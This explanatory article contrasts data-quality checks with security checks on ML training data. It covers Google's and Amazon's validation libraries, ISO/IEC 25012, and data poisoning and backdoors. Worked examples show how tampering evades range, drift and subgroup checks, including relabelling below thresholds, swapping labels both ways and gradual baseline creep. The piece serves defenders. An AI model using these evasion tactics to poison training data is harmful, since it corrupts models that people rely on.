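# Data-quality checks and security checks against tampering with AI training data

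## Accidental errors, deliberate changes and the checks built for each

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from data. A training pipeline is the series of steps that collect, clean, label and store these data and feed them to a model during training. Pipelines routinely include data-quality checks, which test whether data meet stated requirements, such as that every record has a date or that no recorded weight is negative. Engineers built these checks to find accidents, such as a software bug that swaps two columns, a typing error or a sensor that stops reporting. The result of a data-quality check is the same whatever caused the failure. A security check is a test or control whose designers assumed that someone would try to get past it.

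Computer scientists have long distinguished accidental errors from deliberate changes. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrasted "Murphy's" computer, where things go wrong by chance, with cryptographic protocols, where an opponent can alter messages at will. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, wrote that an intelligent adversary makes things fail in the worst way at the worst moment, and does so repeatedly. Checks on training data began as a way to catch accidental errors, but they are often the first checks that a deliberately altered record goes through.

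### Where someone can alter the data

Training data can be tampered with at its source, before developers obtain it. Developers get many datasets from collection services and online data hubs. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) gives the example of Wikipedia, which periodically publishes a downloadable copy of its user-written pages.

Automatic collection gives attackers another way to tamper with training data. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day. That is too many to examine by hand, so security companies run pipelines that automatically gather samples, extract features from them and retrain detection models. As a result, people who write malware also contribute to the data used to train these models.

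Attackers can tamper with labels separately from records, because the person who supplies a record often doesn't control its label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an attacker who submits a file to a threat-intelligence platform, where anti-virus signatures or some other outside method will label it. A dishonest annotator, by contrast, controls only the label.

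Insiders and network intruders can reach stored data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, therefore recommends recording the data's provenance, meaning where they came from, who has held them and what anyone has done to them. It also recommends cryptographic hashes, short file fingerprints that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file.

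Finally, someone can alter the check itself. Anyone who can edit a check's settings, such as an upper limit or a list of allowed values, can widen them. Some checks also learn what is normal from reference data that the operators assume to be clean. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors for attacks on industrial plants. Operators retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its normal signals shift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can change what the detector classifies as normal so much that it misses a later, real attack.

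### What the checks test

In *Data Validation*, Dutch official statisticians van der Loo and de Jonge (2020) define a check as a function that takes any dataset someone could have observed and returns True or False. They require that both answers be possible, because a rule that passes everything or nothing does not separate valid data from invalid.

Format validation checks that a value has the expected type, structure or pattern. In a table of people's ages and jobs, it rejects the word "employed" in the age column. A range check tests whether a value lies between set limits or in a list of allowed values, so it rejects an age of −5. A range check needs only one value at a time, but other rules combine several. The rule that employed people must be at least 15 uses two columns, and a minimum for the average age uses every row in the table. A schema is a written description of the columns,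 types, ranges and allowed values that a dataset should have, and validation software can test each new batch of data against it.

A drift check compares the distribution of values in new data with that in earlier data. Official statisticians use a simple version. One example in *validation levels*, from the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, allows a figure to differ by at most 10% from the previous period. An outlier filter removes records that lie far from the rest; researchers call this data sanitization when it is used against attacks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls accuracy and completeness data quality characteristics, and it calls a number that scores one of them a data quality measure, where researchers would say metric.

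### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. In label flipping, the attacker changes a record's label, the correct answer attached to it, but not the record itself. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters records so that they mislead the model even though their labels still look correct. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

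Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested label flipping and a backdoor on simple image classifiers. They trained each model on 8,000 small greyscale images of either handwritten digits or clothing, and altered 5, 10 or 20% of them. When they gave a fifth of the digits a random wrong label, the accuracy of a logistic regression model fell from 90% to 83%, but a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) lost less than one point. For the backdoor, they put a small white square in the corner of some images and relabelled those images as class 0. The models then assigned 96.7 to 100% of test images with the square to class 0, while their accuracy on ordinary digits fell by at most slightly more than one point. A developer who monitored only ordinary accuracy would probably have noticed the flipped labels in the logistic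 regression model, but would have had little reason to suspect the backdoor.

Both attacks used only allowed values. White is a valid pixel colour, and every false label was one of the ten classes. A range check would therefore have passed all the altered data, including the labels that Khan and Abusaqer flipped at random.

### The accepted set

The explanation lies in what a check accepts. For European official statisticians, as Morente-Oria (2025), in *Definitions*, explains, validation means verifying that a combination of values belongs to a set of acceptable combinations. Call that set A. Passing does not guarantee that data are correct, while failing guarantees that they are incorrect. (The second half holds only for hard rules, such as that children cannot be older than their parents. Failing a soft rule, such as a comparison with past values, only makes a value suspicious.)

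Suppose an accident replaces a correct value with a wrong one, and every wrong value is equally likely. The check catches the error if the new value falls outside A, so the probability of catching it, q, is the share of possible wrong values that lie outside A. With n independent errors, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which rises quickly towards 1 as n grows.

If someone who knows A picks the wrong value, they pick one inside A. For such changes q is 0, so 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ is 0 for any n.

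A range check that accepts ages from 0 to 120 in a three-digit field rejects 879 of the 1,000 possible entries, so it catches 87.9% of random replacements. If three ages are independently replaced at random, the check catches at least one of them 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.121³). But if someone deliberately changes a 34-year-old's age to 064, the check accepts the entry, and it would accept ten thousand changes of this kind.

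| Change to a recorded age of 34 | Chance of catching one change | Chance of catching at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| Random three-digit entry | 87.9% | 99.8% |
| One digit mistyped at random | 33.3% | 70.4% |
| Value chosen from 0 to 120 | 0% | 0% |

The middle row shows that q depends on the errors as much as on the check. There are 27 ways to mistype one digit of 034, and only the nine that change the first digit put the age out of range. So even for accidents, a detection rate applies only to a given kind of accident.

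Adding rules shrinks A. If employed people must be at least 15, the accepted ages for an employed person fall from 121 to 106, and the check now catches 89.4% of random replacements. An informed attacker still has 106 ages to choose from, but the extra rule limits what they can achieve. An attacker who wants to change an employed person's age to ten must give up or change the job field too. In the extreme case, A contains only the true value, so the check rejects every false one. Comparing a file's hash with a trusted copy of that hash achieves this in practice.

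A drift check also has an accepted set, which consists of whole datasets. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can change how often two features occur together without changing how common either one is. For example, if one record has the values 0 and 1 in two columns and another has 1 and 0, an attacker can change them to 1 and 1, and 0 and 0. Each column still holds one 0 and one 1, so a drift check that compares each column separately misses the change, although the two features now agree where they used to differ. Comparing every pair of columns would expose the change, given trustworthy figures for the clean data. Mohus and colleagues consider this comparison infeasible in practice. They are probably right for images, where an attacker can pick features that nobody has listed, but a table with 20 columns has only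 190 pairs, which a computer can compare with little computation.

Eurostat's 10% example has another gap, because it compares each figure with the one from the previous period. Someone could raise a figure by 10% every period and pass the check each time, and after eight periods the figure would have more than doubled.

### Who gets caught

A detection rate measured on accidental errors therefore does not show how well a check catches changes made by attackers who know the rule. A tester who scatters random errors through a table and counts how many the checks find estimates q only for those errors. The range check on ages could catch 87.9% of the errors in that test but none of the changes made by someone who has read the schema.

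But many people who falsify data are careless or have not read the schema, and ordinary statistical checks do catch them. A well-documented case comes from medicine. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (De Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a stroke-prevention trial from the early 1990s with 7,040 patients in 60 centres. One centre had enrolled 438 patients, most of whom, investigators later found, had never received the trial drugs. Analysts who had not been told which centre it was ran 838 statistical tests comparing each centre with all the others. Five centres stood out, and the fraudulent one ranked second. Its blood pressures and laboratory results varied far too little, and it had reported no minor side effects. The analysis would have flagged the centre after a quarter of its data had arrived, about a year before the trial's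 own staff became suspicious.

This success supports only limited conclusions. The centre that ranked first was honest but had older, sicker patients, so a flag was only a reason to investigate. The falsifier could not have prepared for the test, because the reanalysis took place in 2020, decades after the fraud. The known cases are also only those that somebody detected. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that fabricated patient data can be statistically plausible and set off no automated flag. It cites an audit in which journal editors examined the individual patient data of 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them.

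For a simple rule, moreover, being informed takes very little. Nobody needs access to a schema to guess that an age field accepts 64.

### Starting from an attacker

The designer of a security check starts from a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, controls and wants. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker during training may control some of the data, their labels, the model's parameters or the code. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. White-box attackers may be rare, but evaluators assume them in order to test a system against the worst case, which in the age example means reporting the 0%.

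Anderson and Needham recount a bank fraud that shows what happens when designers don't ask what an attacker could change. A large British bank stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card, so that cash machines could check it while the mainframe was busy. A criminal with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. The account number and PIN were both valid, but nothing linked them. Asking what a cardholder could rewrite would have given the designers a reason to link them, as interbank standards later did.

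The same distinction appears in the codes that computers attach to data to detect changes. NIST's glossary describes an error detection code as redundant bits used to detect unintentional changes. A message authentication code, according to NIST, uses a secret key to detect both accidental and intentional changes. Someone who alters a file can recompute an ordinary error detection code to match, but can't produce a valid authentication code without the key.

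### Whether quality and security are one subject

One might object that the distinction between accidental errors and deliberate changes is unnecessary, because tampered data are simply wrong data, and a pipeline that keeps out wrong data works regardless of whether anyone meant to corrupt them.

Data-quality checks and security checks overlap considerably. A false record harms a model in the same way whether someone entered it by mistake or on purpose, and a range check that rejects an age of 300 rejects it in both cases. NSA guidance treats inaccurate third-party data as one risk, whether the inaccuracy is accidental or malicious. Both fields also use the term "integrity". In information security it means, in NIST's words, "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", but the definition of data integrity that the NSA guidance quotes also includes conformity with business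 rules, which is a matter of quality. The tests that exposed the fraudulent trial centre also detect sloppy record-keeping and poor training, which de Viron and colleagues say are far more common than fraud.

Methods also carry over, mostly from security checks to quality checks. An authentication code detects accidental changes as well as deliberate ones, and Anderson and Needham hoped that work on systems controlled by an adversary ("Satan's computer") would help with systems that fail by accident ("Murphy's"). *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) takes a similar approach with SAVAGE, a method that searches for the realistic data errors that do the most damage to a pipeline, including its cleaning steps.

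A check's success rate against accidental errors does not show how well it will catch deliberate changes. An attacker who learns of a range check can pick a value that passes it, whereas people make the same typing errors whether or not the check exists. Some tampered data also contain no error that a quality rule could describe. In clean-label poisoning, an attacker can mislead the model with a record that has the right format, plausible values and a label that any honest reviewer would confirm.

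## Schema and range checks in Google's and Amazon's pipelines

Google and Amazon have both published software they wrote to check their own data. In *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation*, Mewald and Polyzotis (2018) released Google's free library for developers whose data often arrive continuously, in batches too large to inspect by hand. Amazon's researchers published a similar library, Deequ, the same year.

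Data-validation software is useful because a model can train on bad data without any visible failure. A conventional program often crashes when a field is missing or has the wrong type. A machine-learning pipeline can keep running, according to *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019). The error may surface only later, as worse predictions.

### Google's TensorFlow Data Validation

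The software computes statistics for a batch of training data, such as which columns it has, how often each one is filled in and how often each value occurs. It then drafts a schema from these statistics, including the share of records that must have a value in each column. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning project, describes this draft as "best-effort", and developers are expected to review and correct it.

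The software then compares the statistics of each new batch with the schema. In an example from TensorFlow, fewer than 1% of the entries in the payment type column are "Prcard", a value the schema does not list. The software reports the value, and a person decides what it means. If it is an error, they should fix the data before training. If it is a legitimate new kind of payment, they can add it to the schema with one line of code, and later batches that contain it will pass.

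A separate check measures drift between consecutive batches, such as two days of training data. For a column of categories, the software calculates the share of records with each value in both batches and takes the largest change:

d = max over all values v of |p(v) − q(v)|

Here p(v) is the share of records with value v in the old batch and q(v) is the share in the new one. If cash payments rise from 30% to 34% and card payments fall from 70% to 66%, d is 0.04. The software raises an alarm when d is above a threshold the developer has chosen. For numbers, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the two distributions as a whole. According to TensorFlow's documentation, finding a good threshold usually takes knowledge of the subject and some trial and error.

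The same formula can compare training data with serving data, the data that a finished model receives in use. This comparison usually can't reveal false labels, because serving data normally come without the labels that the model is used to predict.

### Amazon's Deequ

Deequ starts from rules that a developer writes. In *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018) called them "unit tests" for data, after the automatic tests programmers use to check that a piece of code works. Their example is a video-streaming service that collects viewing logs, partly to train a model that recommends films. The developer requires that every entry has a customer number and a title, that viewing starts before it ends, that the priority field contains only "hi" or "lo", and that there are no more distinct titles than films in the catalogue.

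Deequ computes a number for each rule and compares it with the requirement. In the sample output, only 83.3% of entries have an allowed priority, so the rule requiring 100% fails, and the developer gets the figure along with the failure. Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues suggest in *Deequ* that a pipeline could then stop, quarantine the data and notify an engineer.

Deequ also stores these numbers and tracks them from batch to batch. In the streaming example, it issues a warning if the size of a new batch is more than three standard deviations (a measure of how much the sizes usually vary) from the average of earlier batches, and an error if it is more than four. Another rule tests whether some columns predict another. Deequ trains a small model to predict a customer's country from their postcode and city, and the rule fails if the model's precision falls below 99%.

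Like Google's software, Deequ can draft rules from existing data. For example, if a column has only a few distinct values, it suggests accepting only those values in future. Schelter and colleagues tested this on data about 5,180 Twitter users, drafting rules from a tenth of the records and checking them against the rest. The suggested list of ten languages covered 99.1% of the remaining users but omitted rarer languages, such as Turkish and Hungarian. The failed check also led the researchers to notice that the column contained both "en-gb" and "en-GB". They have a person accept or reject each suggestion.

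### The faults the designers had in mind

Schelter and colleagues expected faulty logs to come from bugs in program code, lost data, new software releases and changes in what a column means. The shorter Deequ paper gives a rule that film trailers must last between 30 and 300 seconds. The rule catches an engineer's accidental switch from seconds to milliseconds, which multiplies every value by 1,000. It also catches missing durations that a program has filled in with 0.

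Google's early users found similar faults. One team, whose product used machine learning to collect feedback from app users, discovered that a text column was in lower case in the serving data but in mixed case in the training data. The model therefore met values in use that it had never seen in training. Converting the training data to lower case measurably improved the model. Another team was moving to a new machine-learning platform when the checks showed that many training records lacked some features, and the team traced the gap to a bug. By 2019, according to Zinkevich and colleagues, hundreds of Google product teams were using the system on several petabytes of data a day. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

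Both systems remain in use in 2026. Google's wider pipeline platform, TFX, received an update in June (TensorFlow, *TFX 1.21.0 Release*), and TensorFlow's *TFX* page lists that release with version 1.21.0 of the validation library. Ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow-data-validation* page lists about 120,000 downloads of the library in one month, though many were probably automatic installations. Google also offers the checks inside BigQuery, its cloud data warehouse. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Glue Data Quality, a service it built on Deequ.

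### A tampered batch of loans

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 loan records, each of 20 regions has 500 loans, of which 100 (20%) are unrepaid. Each record contains a loan number, the borrower's age, a region code and a label, "repaid" or "unrepaid", that a model will learn to predict. The schema allows ages from 18 to 100 and the 20 known region codes, and another rule forbids repeated loan numbers. The previous batch had the same size and rates.

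Suppose a faulty import enters some ages as 999, gives a few loans an unknown region code and copies 3,000 of the rows. The range check rejects the ages, and the list of allowed values excludes the region code. The copies break the rule on loan numbers, since only 7,000 of the 10,000 numbers occur exactly once. They also increase the batch to 13,000 rows, which a check on batch size would flag unless sizes usually vary a lot. These checks would catch the same changes equally well if someone had made them on purpose.

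Suppose someone instead relabels all 100 unrepaid loans in one region as repaid. A model trained on this data would probably learn that borrowers in that region almost always repay. No age, region code or loan number has changed, and "repaid" is an allowed label. Only the drift check could flag the change, and whether it does depends on which share it measures.

| Share measured | Before | After | Drift | Result with a threshold of 0.05 |
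|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaid loans among all loans | 20% | 19% | 0.01 | Passes |
| Unrepaid loans from this region among all loans | 1% | 0% | 0.01 | Passes |
| Unrepaid loans among this region's loans | 20% | 0% | 0.20 | Alarm |

The middle row shows that the developer has to calculate the rate within the region, because comparing the frequencies of pairs of values (here, region and label) isn't enough. The region supplies only a twentieth of the loans, so even a complete change there barely affects a share of the whole batch.

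Schelter and colleagues call a value syntactically accurate if it belongs to the permitted set, and semantically accurate if it matches the real world. If a product is red, recording its colour as "blue" is syntactically accurate but semantically wrong. The false "repaid" labels are wrong in the same way, so they pass the rules on types, ranges and allowed values, which test only syntactic accuracy.

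A stricter threshold for the whole batch would not solve the problem. If loans default independently, the unrepaid rates of two untampered batches of 10,000 will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. A threshold just low enough to catch a drift of 0.01 would therefore give a false alarm on about 8% of untampered batches. Developers who want few false alarms will choose a higher threshold. Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function* gives a default threshold of 0.3 for BigQuery's version of the check. At that setting, someone could relabel every unrepaid loan in the batch, a drift of 0.20, without triggering an alarm.

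The threshold also doesn't limit how many labels someone can change, because it applies only to the net effect. If they relabelled 1,000 unrepaid loans as repaid and 1,000 repaid loans as unrepaid, a fifth of all labels would be wrong, but the overall rate would still be 20%.

### Checking each region

Both libraries can calculate statistics for separate groups, but only if a developer asks for them. TensorFlow's documentation shows how to divide the data by country, or by country and state together. By default, the software computes statistics only for the whole dataset.

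Schelter and colleagues demonstrated a group-by-group check on Reddit comments from May 2015. They imagined a developer who wants to train a question-answering model on the comments and needs to know when trolls are active. For each discussion board, Deequ calculated the daily share of comments that Reddit had marked as controversial and flagged days when it was more than three standard deviations above the board's earlier average. The share peaked suddenly on boards such as "cringepics" and "chicagobulls". These peaks coincided with large numbers of deleted users, and the researchers concluded that trolling was the cause. An ordinary quality check detected deliberate behaviour in this case, although the trolls had no reason to keep the statistic normal.

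In the loan example, a check by region would easily catch the relabelling, but it needs a higher threshold because a rate based on 500 loans varies more by chance than one based on 10,000. With a threshold of 0.05, an honest region would cause a false alarm between 4 and 5% of the time. With 20 regions, about six in ten honest batches would cause at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.10 would reduce this to less than one batch in 500, and the drift of 0.20 would still cause an alarm. However, someone could then relabel 50 of the region's 100 unrepaid loans and pass the check.

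### Why nobody can check every subgroup

An attacker who knows about the regional check could target a different group, such as self-employed borrowers in their thirties. Checking every subgroup is impractical because there are too many of them and most are too small.

Suppose the records also contain six age bands, ten occupations and five loan purposes. A subgroup can fix each of the four columns to one value or leave it open, which gives 21 × 7 × 11 × 6 − 1 = 9,701 subgroups, not counting the whole batch. If the check on each subgroup had a 1% false-alarm rate, an untampered batch would still produce about 97 false alarms. Nobody could investigate that many for every batch, and people who receive dozens of false alarms soon stop reading them.

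The developer could require much stronger evidence before each check raises an alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a batch below 5%, each of the 9,701 checks could raise a false alarm no more than about five times in a million. But the checks would then miss tampering in small groups. If a fifth of loans are normally unrepaid, an untampered group of n loans has a 0.8ⁿ chance of containing no unrepaid loans. That chance is 11% for ten loans and drops below five in a million only when the group has at least 55. Someone could therefore relabel every unrepaid loan in a group of 50 as repaid without causing an alarm.

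More data would help by making every group larger, but each added column multiplies the number of groups. The 9,701 groups are only the ones that the columns define. An attacker can pick borrowers by something that no column records, or pick a hundred loans from different regions and occupations.

It is most practical to check a short list of groups where false labels would do the most harm. For a lender, these might be regions, loan purposes and the brokers who submit applications. The list should come from a threat model, because the most useful groups to check are those whose data someone could both tamper with and profit from changing. For example, a broker who supplies both the applications and the repayment reports for their own customers can alter the data for a whole group at once.

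### Tampering that ordinary checks catch

Ordinary checks stop many crude changes and force a careful attacker to make smaller ones. The table lists the main kinds of tampering they catch and a version of each that passes.

| Deliberate change | Check that catches it | Version that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Entering impossible values, such as an age of 999 | Range check | A false value within the range |
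| Inventing a category, such as a new region code | List of allowed values | A false but existing code |
| Copying records to give them more weight in training | Uniqueness rule or batch size | A modest number of copies with new loan numbers |
| Deleting many records or emptying a field | Batch size or completeness | Deleting a few chosen records |
| Changing a customer's country but not their postcode | Rule that compares columns | Changing both fields |
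| Relabelling a large share of the batch in one direction | Drift check on the label | Staying below the threshold, or swapping labels both ways |
| Relabelling most of a region | Drift check for each region | Choosing a small group or one that nobody checks |

An attacker can enter a false age within the allowed range with no extra effort, but changing a country and a postcode together takes more care because the new pair may contradict the customer's telephone number or delivery address. Even rules that compare columns allow some tampering. A rule that requires 99% precision, such as the one in the streaming example, can pass a batch in which slightly less than 1% of the countries are wrong.

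In *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, a review from Amazon, Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues also note that checks of this kind test the data without regard to the model that will use them. The checks can therefore raise an alarm about a column that the model ignores and miss a small change that greatly affects the model. In the review's example of a missed change, people deliberately misspell words and replace letters with digits to get past filters for adult language. Outlier filters examine individual records instead of whole batches, but a relabelled loan may look no more unusual than a correctly labelled one.

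### Moving the baseline gradually

A check based on incoming data may end up based on altered data. When Deequ drafts rules, it suggests a list of allowed values taken from those already in the column. If a developer redrafts the rules from a batch that contains false region codes and approves the result without noticing them, the new rules will accept those codes. TensorFlow's software avoids part of this problem because it keeps using the schema it generated until somebody changes it.

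Checks that track statistics over time are more exposed to tampering because they update automatically. According to AWS's documentation, each run of the *DetectAnomalies* check saves its result, and later runs use all the saved results to detect anomalies. The Deequ method in the streaming example similarly tracks batch sizes with a running average and standard deviation.

The loan example shows how far someone could move such a baseline. Suppose that in 30 honest batches the unrepaid rate averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. A rule that accepts anything within three standard deviations rejects a rate below 18.8%. Now someone relabels just enough loans in each new batch to put its rate 2.9 standard deviations below the running average. Every batch passes, and each one lowers the average slightly and, more importantly, increases the standard deviation. After ten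 batches the standard deviation has grown to about 1.0 points, and the rule accepts rates down to about 16.5%, including a rate of 17% that it would have rejected at the start.

Comparing every batch with a fixed set of trusted figures, as well as with recent ones, would expose this slow change. In the example, the first altered batch would pass the fixed limit of 18.8%, but the second would fall below it. However, AWS's *Anomaly detection in Amazon Glue Data Quality* notes that fixed rules reflect a business at the time someone writes them, and that data change along with the business. In a recession, the honest unrepaid rate might rise to 25%, and someone would have to decide whether to replace the trusted figures. That decision should rest on evidence from outside the pipeline, such as bank statements for a sample of loans, because the batch cannot show whether the change is genuine.

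### Editing the rules

Someone with permission to edit the schema can change the checks directly instead of moving the baseline slowly. They could add any value to the allowed payment types with the same line of code that adds "Prcard". In TensorFlow's software, the schema also contains the drift thresholds, so the same person could raise the threshold for the loan label from 0.05 to 0.5. With Deequ, they could delete a rule or downgrade it from an error to a warning. Deequ compares new batches with past statistics it keeps in a database, and anyone who can write to that database can change those statistics.

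Such edits are hard to recognise as malicious because honest engineers make them too. Biessmann and colleagues describe engineers who declare a column of numbers as text so that the type check rarely fails, since almost any value can be stored as text. An engineer on call has to get a broken pipeline running quickly, and the harm from a weaker check is hard to measure.

Automatic retraining can remove the person who would have noticed a problem. Google Cloud's *Model monitoring overview* advises users to investigate the cause when data have drifted and to adjust the training data before retraining. It also describes how to schedule a check that retrains the model automatically when it finds anomalies, with email notifications switched on. This helps when customers' behaviour has really changed. But if the anomaly comes from tampering and the new training data include the altered records,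 the check will retrain the model on them.

TensorFlow's documentation suggests keeping the schema in a version control system, which records every change to a file. Reviewers can then see who widened a range and when, provided that person cannot also rewrite the record. A security check would also require a second person to approve each change to the rules, thresholds or stored statistics. Data suppliers should not be able to give that approval.

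## ISO/IEC 25012, the general data-quality model

Developers who use Deequ or TensorFlow Data Validation write rules for particular datasets. The international standard ISO/IEC 25012, *Software engineering* (2008), instead lists the ways in which any dataset can be good or bad. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standard jointly, and they reviewed it in 2025 and confirmed the 2008 version as current.

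The standard covers data that a computer system keeps in a structured format, such as a customer database. The data can be text, numbers, dates, images or sounds, but the standard excludes sensor readings that nobody stores. An organisation decides which of its data to evaluate. If it claims to follow the standard, it must show that it has addressed all of the standard's data-quality characteristics, give reasons for leaving any out, or match its own list of characteristics to the standard's. It can therefore leave out every characteristic related to security if it gives reasons.

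The introduction to ISO/IEC 25012 explains why organisations need to manage data quality. Some get data from suppliers whose working methods are weak or unknown. Others combine old systems with new ones, or use ambiguous data. The suggested remedies include training people to avoid data-entry errors and adding consistency checks to software. The introduction doesn't mention anyone altering data on purpose.

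### The 15 characteristics

The standard considers data from two viewpoints. Inherent quality concerns the data themselves, including their values and how these relate to one another. System-dependent quality concerns what hardware and software do with the data, such as making backups. Cooper, in *Mind the Gap*, an introduction to the standard, groups the characteristics by viewpoint:

| Viewpoint | Characteristics |
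|---|---|
| Inherent | Accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility, currentness |
| Both | Accessibility, compliance, confidentiality, efficiency, precision, traceability, understandability |
| System-dependent | Availability, portability, recoverability |

Seven of these characteristics matter most for tampering. Data are accurate if they represent the true value, and consistent if they don't contradict each other or related data. They are credible if users regard them as true and believable. Credibility includes authenticity, which Cooper describes as the truthfulness of origins, attributions and commitments. A record that falsely names a bank as its source lacks authenticity even if its figures are right. Because credibility depends on what users believe, a skilful forgery can seem credible until somebody checks where it came from.

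Traceability means that an audit trail shows who has accessed the data and what has changed. It is narrower than provenance. Cooper points out that it covers the history of a value but not the movement of data between systems, and he recommends adding the latter.

Confidentiality means that only authorised users can access and interpret the data, and availability means that authorised users can retrieve them when needed. Recoverability means that the data keep a specified level of quality and operation after a failure, usually through backups.

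Ordinary validation software tests few of these seven characteristics. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris, 2025) examined seven open-source tools, including Deequ, and matched 25 kinds of check to the standard's definitions. The checks related to only six of the 15 characteristics: accuracy, completeness, consistency, currentness, accessibility and compliance. Of the seven that matter most for tampering, a developer who ran every built-in check would therefore learn something about only two, accuracy and consistency. This is partly because the tools mainly read tables, and a table of loans doesn't show who can open it or whether a backup exists.

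### Integrity

The standard's list of 15 entries includes confidentiality and availability but not integrity, the third traditional aim of information security. *Use of Context in Data Quality Management* (2022) sets this list beside an older one, also with 15 entries, that Wang and Strong drew up from a survey of people who use data. The older list includes "access security" but not integrity.

One could reply that ISO/IEC 25012 covers integrity under other names. ISO/IEC 27000, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), is an overview of the standards for managing information security. Its final draft defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". Both are characteristics in ISO/IEC 25012, so data that score perfectly on both would have integrity by this definition.

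The reply is correct about the definition, but accuracy describes the state of data, not who may change them. Suppose a database wrongly lists a loan as unrepaid, and an intruder changes the label to "repaid". The data are now more accurate, although the change was unauthorised. If an authorised clerk mistypes the label of another loan, the data become less accurate without any break-in.

Other definitions of integrity depend on permission. Electropedia's *integrity* (2019), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, requires that data have "not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized and undetected manner". By that definition, the intruder's correction violates integrity if nobody detects it, but the clerk's mistake does not. NIST's definition, which refers to "improper" modification, is closer to Electropedia's than to ISO/IEC 27000's. *The CIA Triad* (confidentiality, integrity and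 availability), a 2017 book chapter, notes that people use many notions of integrity for different purposes.

The definition in ISO/IEC 27000 works better in its own setting because that document also defines information security as the "preservation" of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It lists fraud, espionage and sabotage among the threats, alongside human error, fire and flood. Organisations that follow this family of standards select controls against such threats. By contrast, evaluating accuracy under ISO/IEC 25012 shows an organisation how many of its values are right on the day of the evaluation, but not whether anyone could change them afterwards.

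Confidentiality fills only part of this gap, because permission to read data is separate from permission to change them. Anyone may read a public dataset, but only its maintainers should be able to edit it. Conversely, someone who submits a malware sample to a security company can add to the company's training data without seeing the other records.

Traceability helps investigators find out who changed a value, but only after the change. Compliance with the relevant laws, standards and rules could cover permission to edit data if one of them restricts editing. An organisation can also add integrity to its own list of characteristics and match the others to the standard. The standard therefore allows an organisation to include protection against tampering but doesn't require it.

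### Turning characteristics into measures

A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2015), or ISO/IEC 25024, provides measures for each of the 15 characteristics. Since integrity is not among them, it has no measures of its own. According to Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, most of the measures are ratios:

X = A/B

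Here B is the number of items that a requirement applies to, and A is the number of those items that meet it. If 10,000 loan records must contain an age from 18 to 100, and 9,950 do, the score is 0.995. Some measures count faults instead, so 0 is the best score. One of these, the risk of inaccuracy, uses the number of outliers.

ISO/IEC 25024 leaves organisations to set their own pass marks, because the score they need depends on the system and its users. It also gives no method for deciding whether a value is accurate. Jung and colleagues note that the measure for syntactic accuracy counts the syntactically accurate values without specifying how to recognise them. Organisations have to write their own rules, and identifying these rules took more time than any other step in assessments of three organisations that Jung and colleagues cite.

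Partly for this reason, Jung and colleagues conclude that organisations hardly use the ISO measures. However, datos.gob.es (2023), the Spanish government's open-data site, describes a national specification, UNE 0081, that bases its data-quality model on both standards. In 2024, ISO and IEC added measures for machine learning in ISO/IEC 5259.

Several of the measures in ISO/IEC 25024 concern security. Encryption usage shows how far an organisation has encrypted the data it should encrypt. Traceability measures cover the logging of user access and changes to values, and recoverability measures include regular backups. To assess credibility, an evaluator considers whether the data come from authoritative sources.

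These measures mostly test whether a protection exists, not whether it would stop an attacker. Encryption keeps data secret but doesn't necessarily prevent changes, as in Anderson and Needham's example of the bank with encrypted PINs. Non-vulnerability, a measure of confidentiality, comes closest to a security check because it can use penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system.

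### A security evaluation based on the standards

In *Data Cybersecurity Evaluation with ISO/IEC 25012*, Verdugo, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) used the two standards to build a security evaluation. They argued that the ISO/IEC 27000 family concentrates on management systems and infrastructure and gives too little coverage to the security of the data itself. They chose five of the 15 characteristics: compliance, confidentiality, traceability, availability and recoverability. They planned to use the evaluation for a certificate from AENOR, a Spanish certification body.

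They tried it on a commercial product that companies use to track their performance. Each characteristic and the product as a whole received a mark from 1 to 5.

| Characteristic | First evaluation | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 4 | 5 |
| Confidentiality | 2 | 2 |
| Traceability | 2 | 3 |
| Availability | 5 | 5 |
| Recoverability | 2 | 4 |
| Overall | 2 | 3 |

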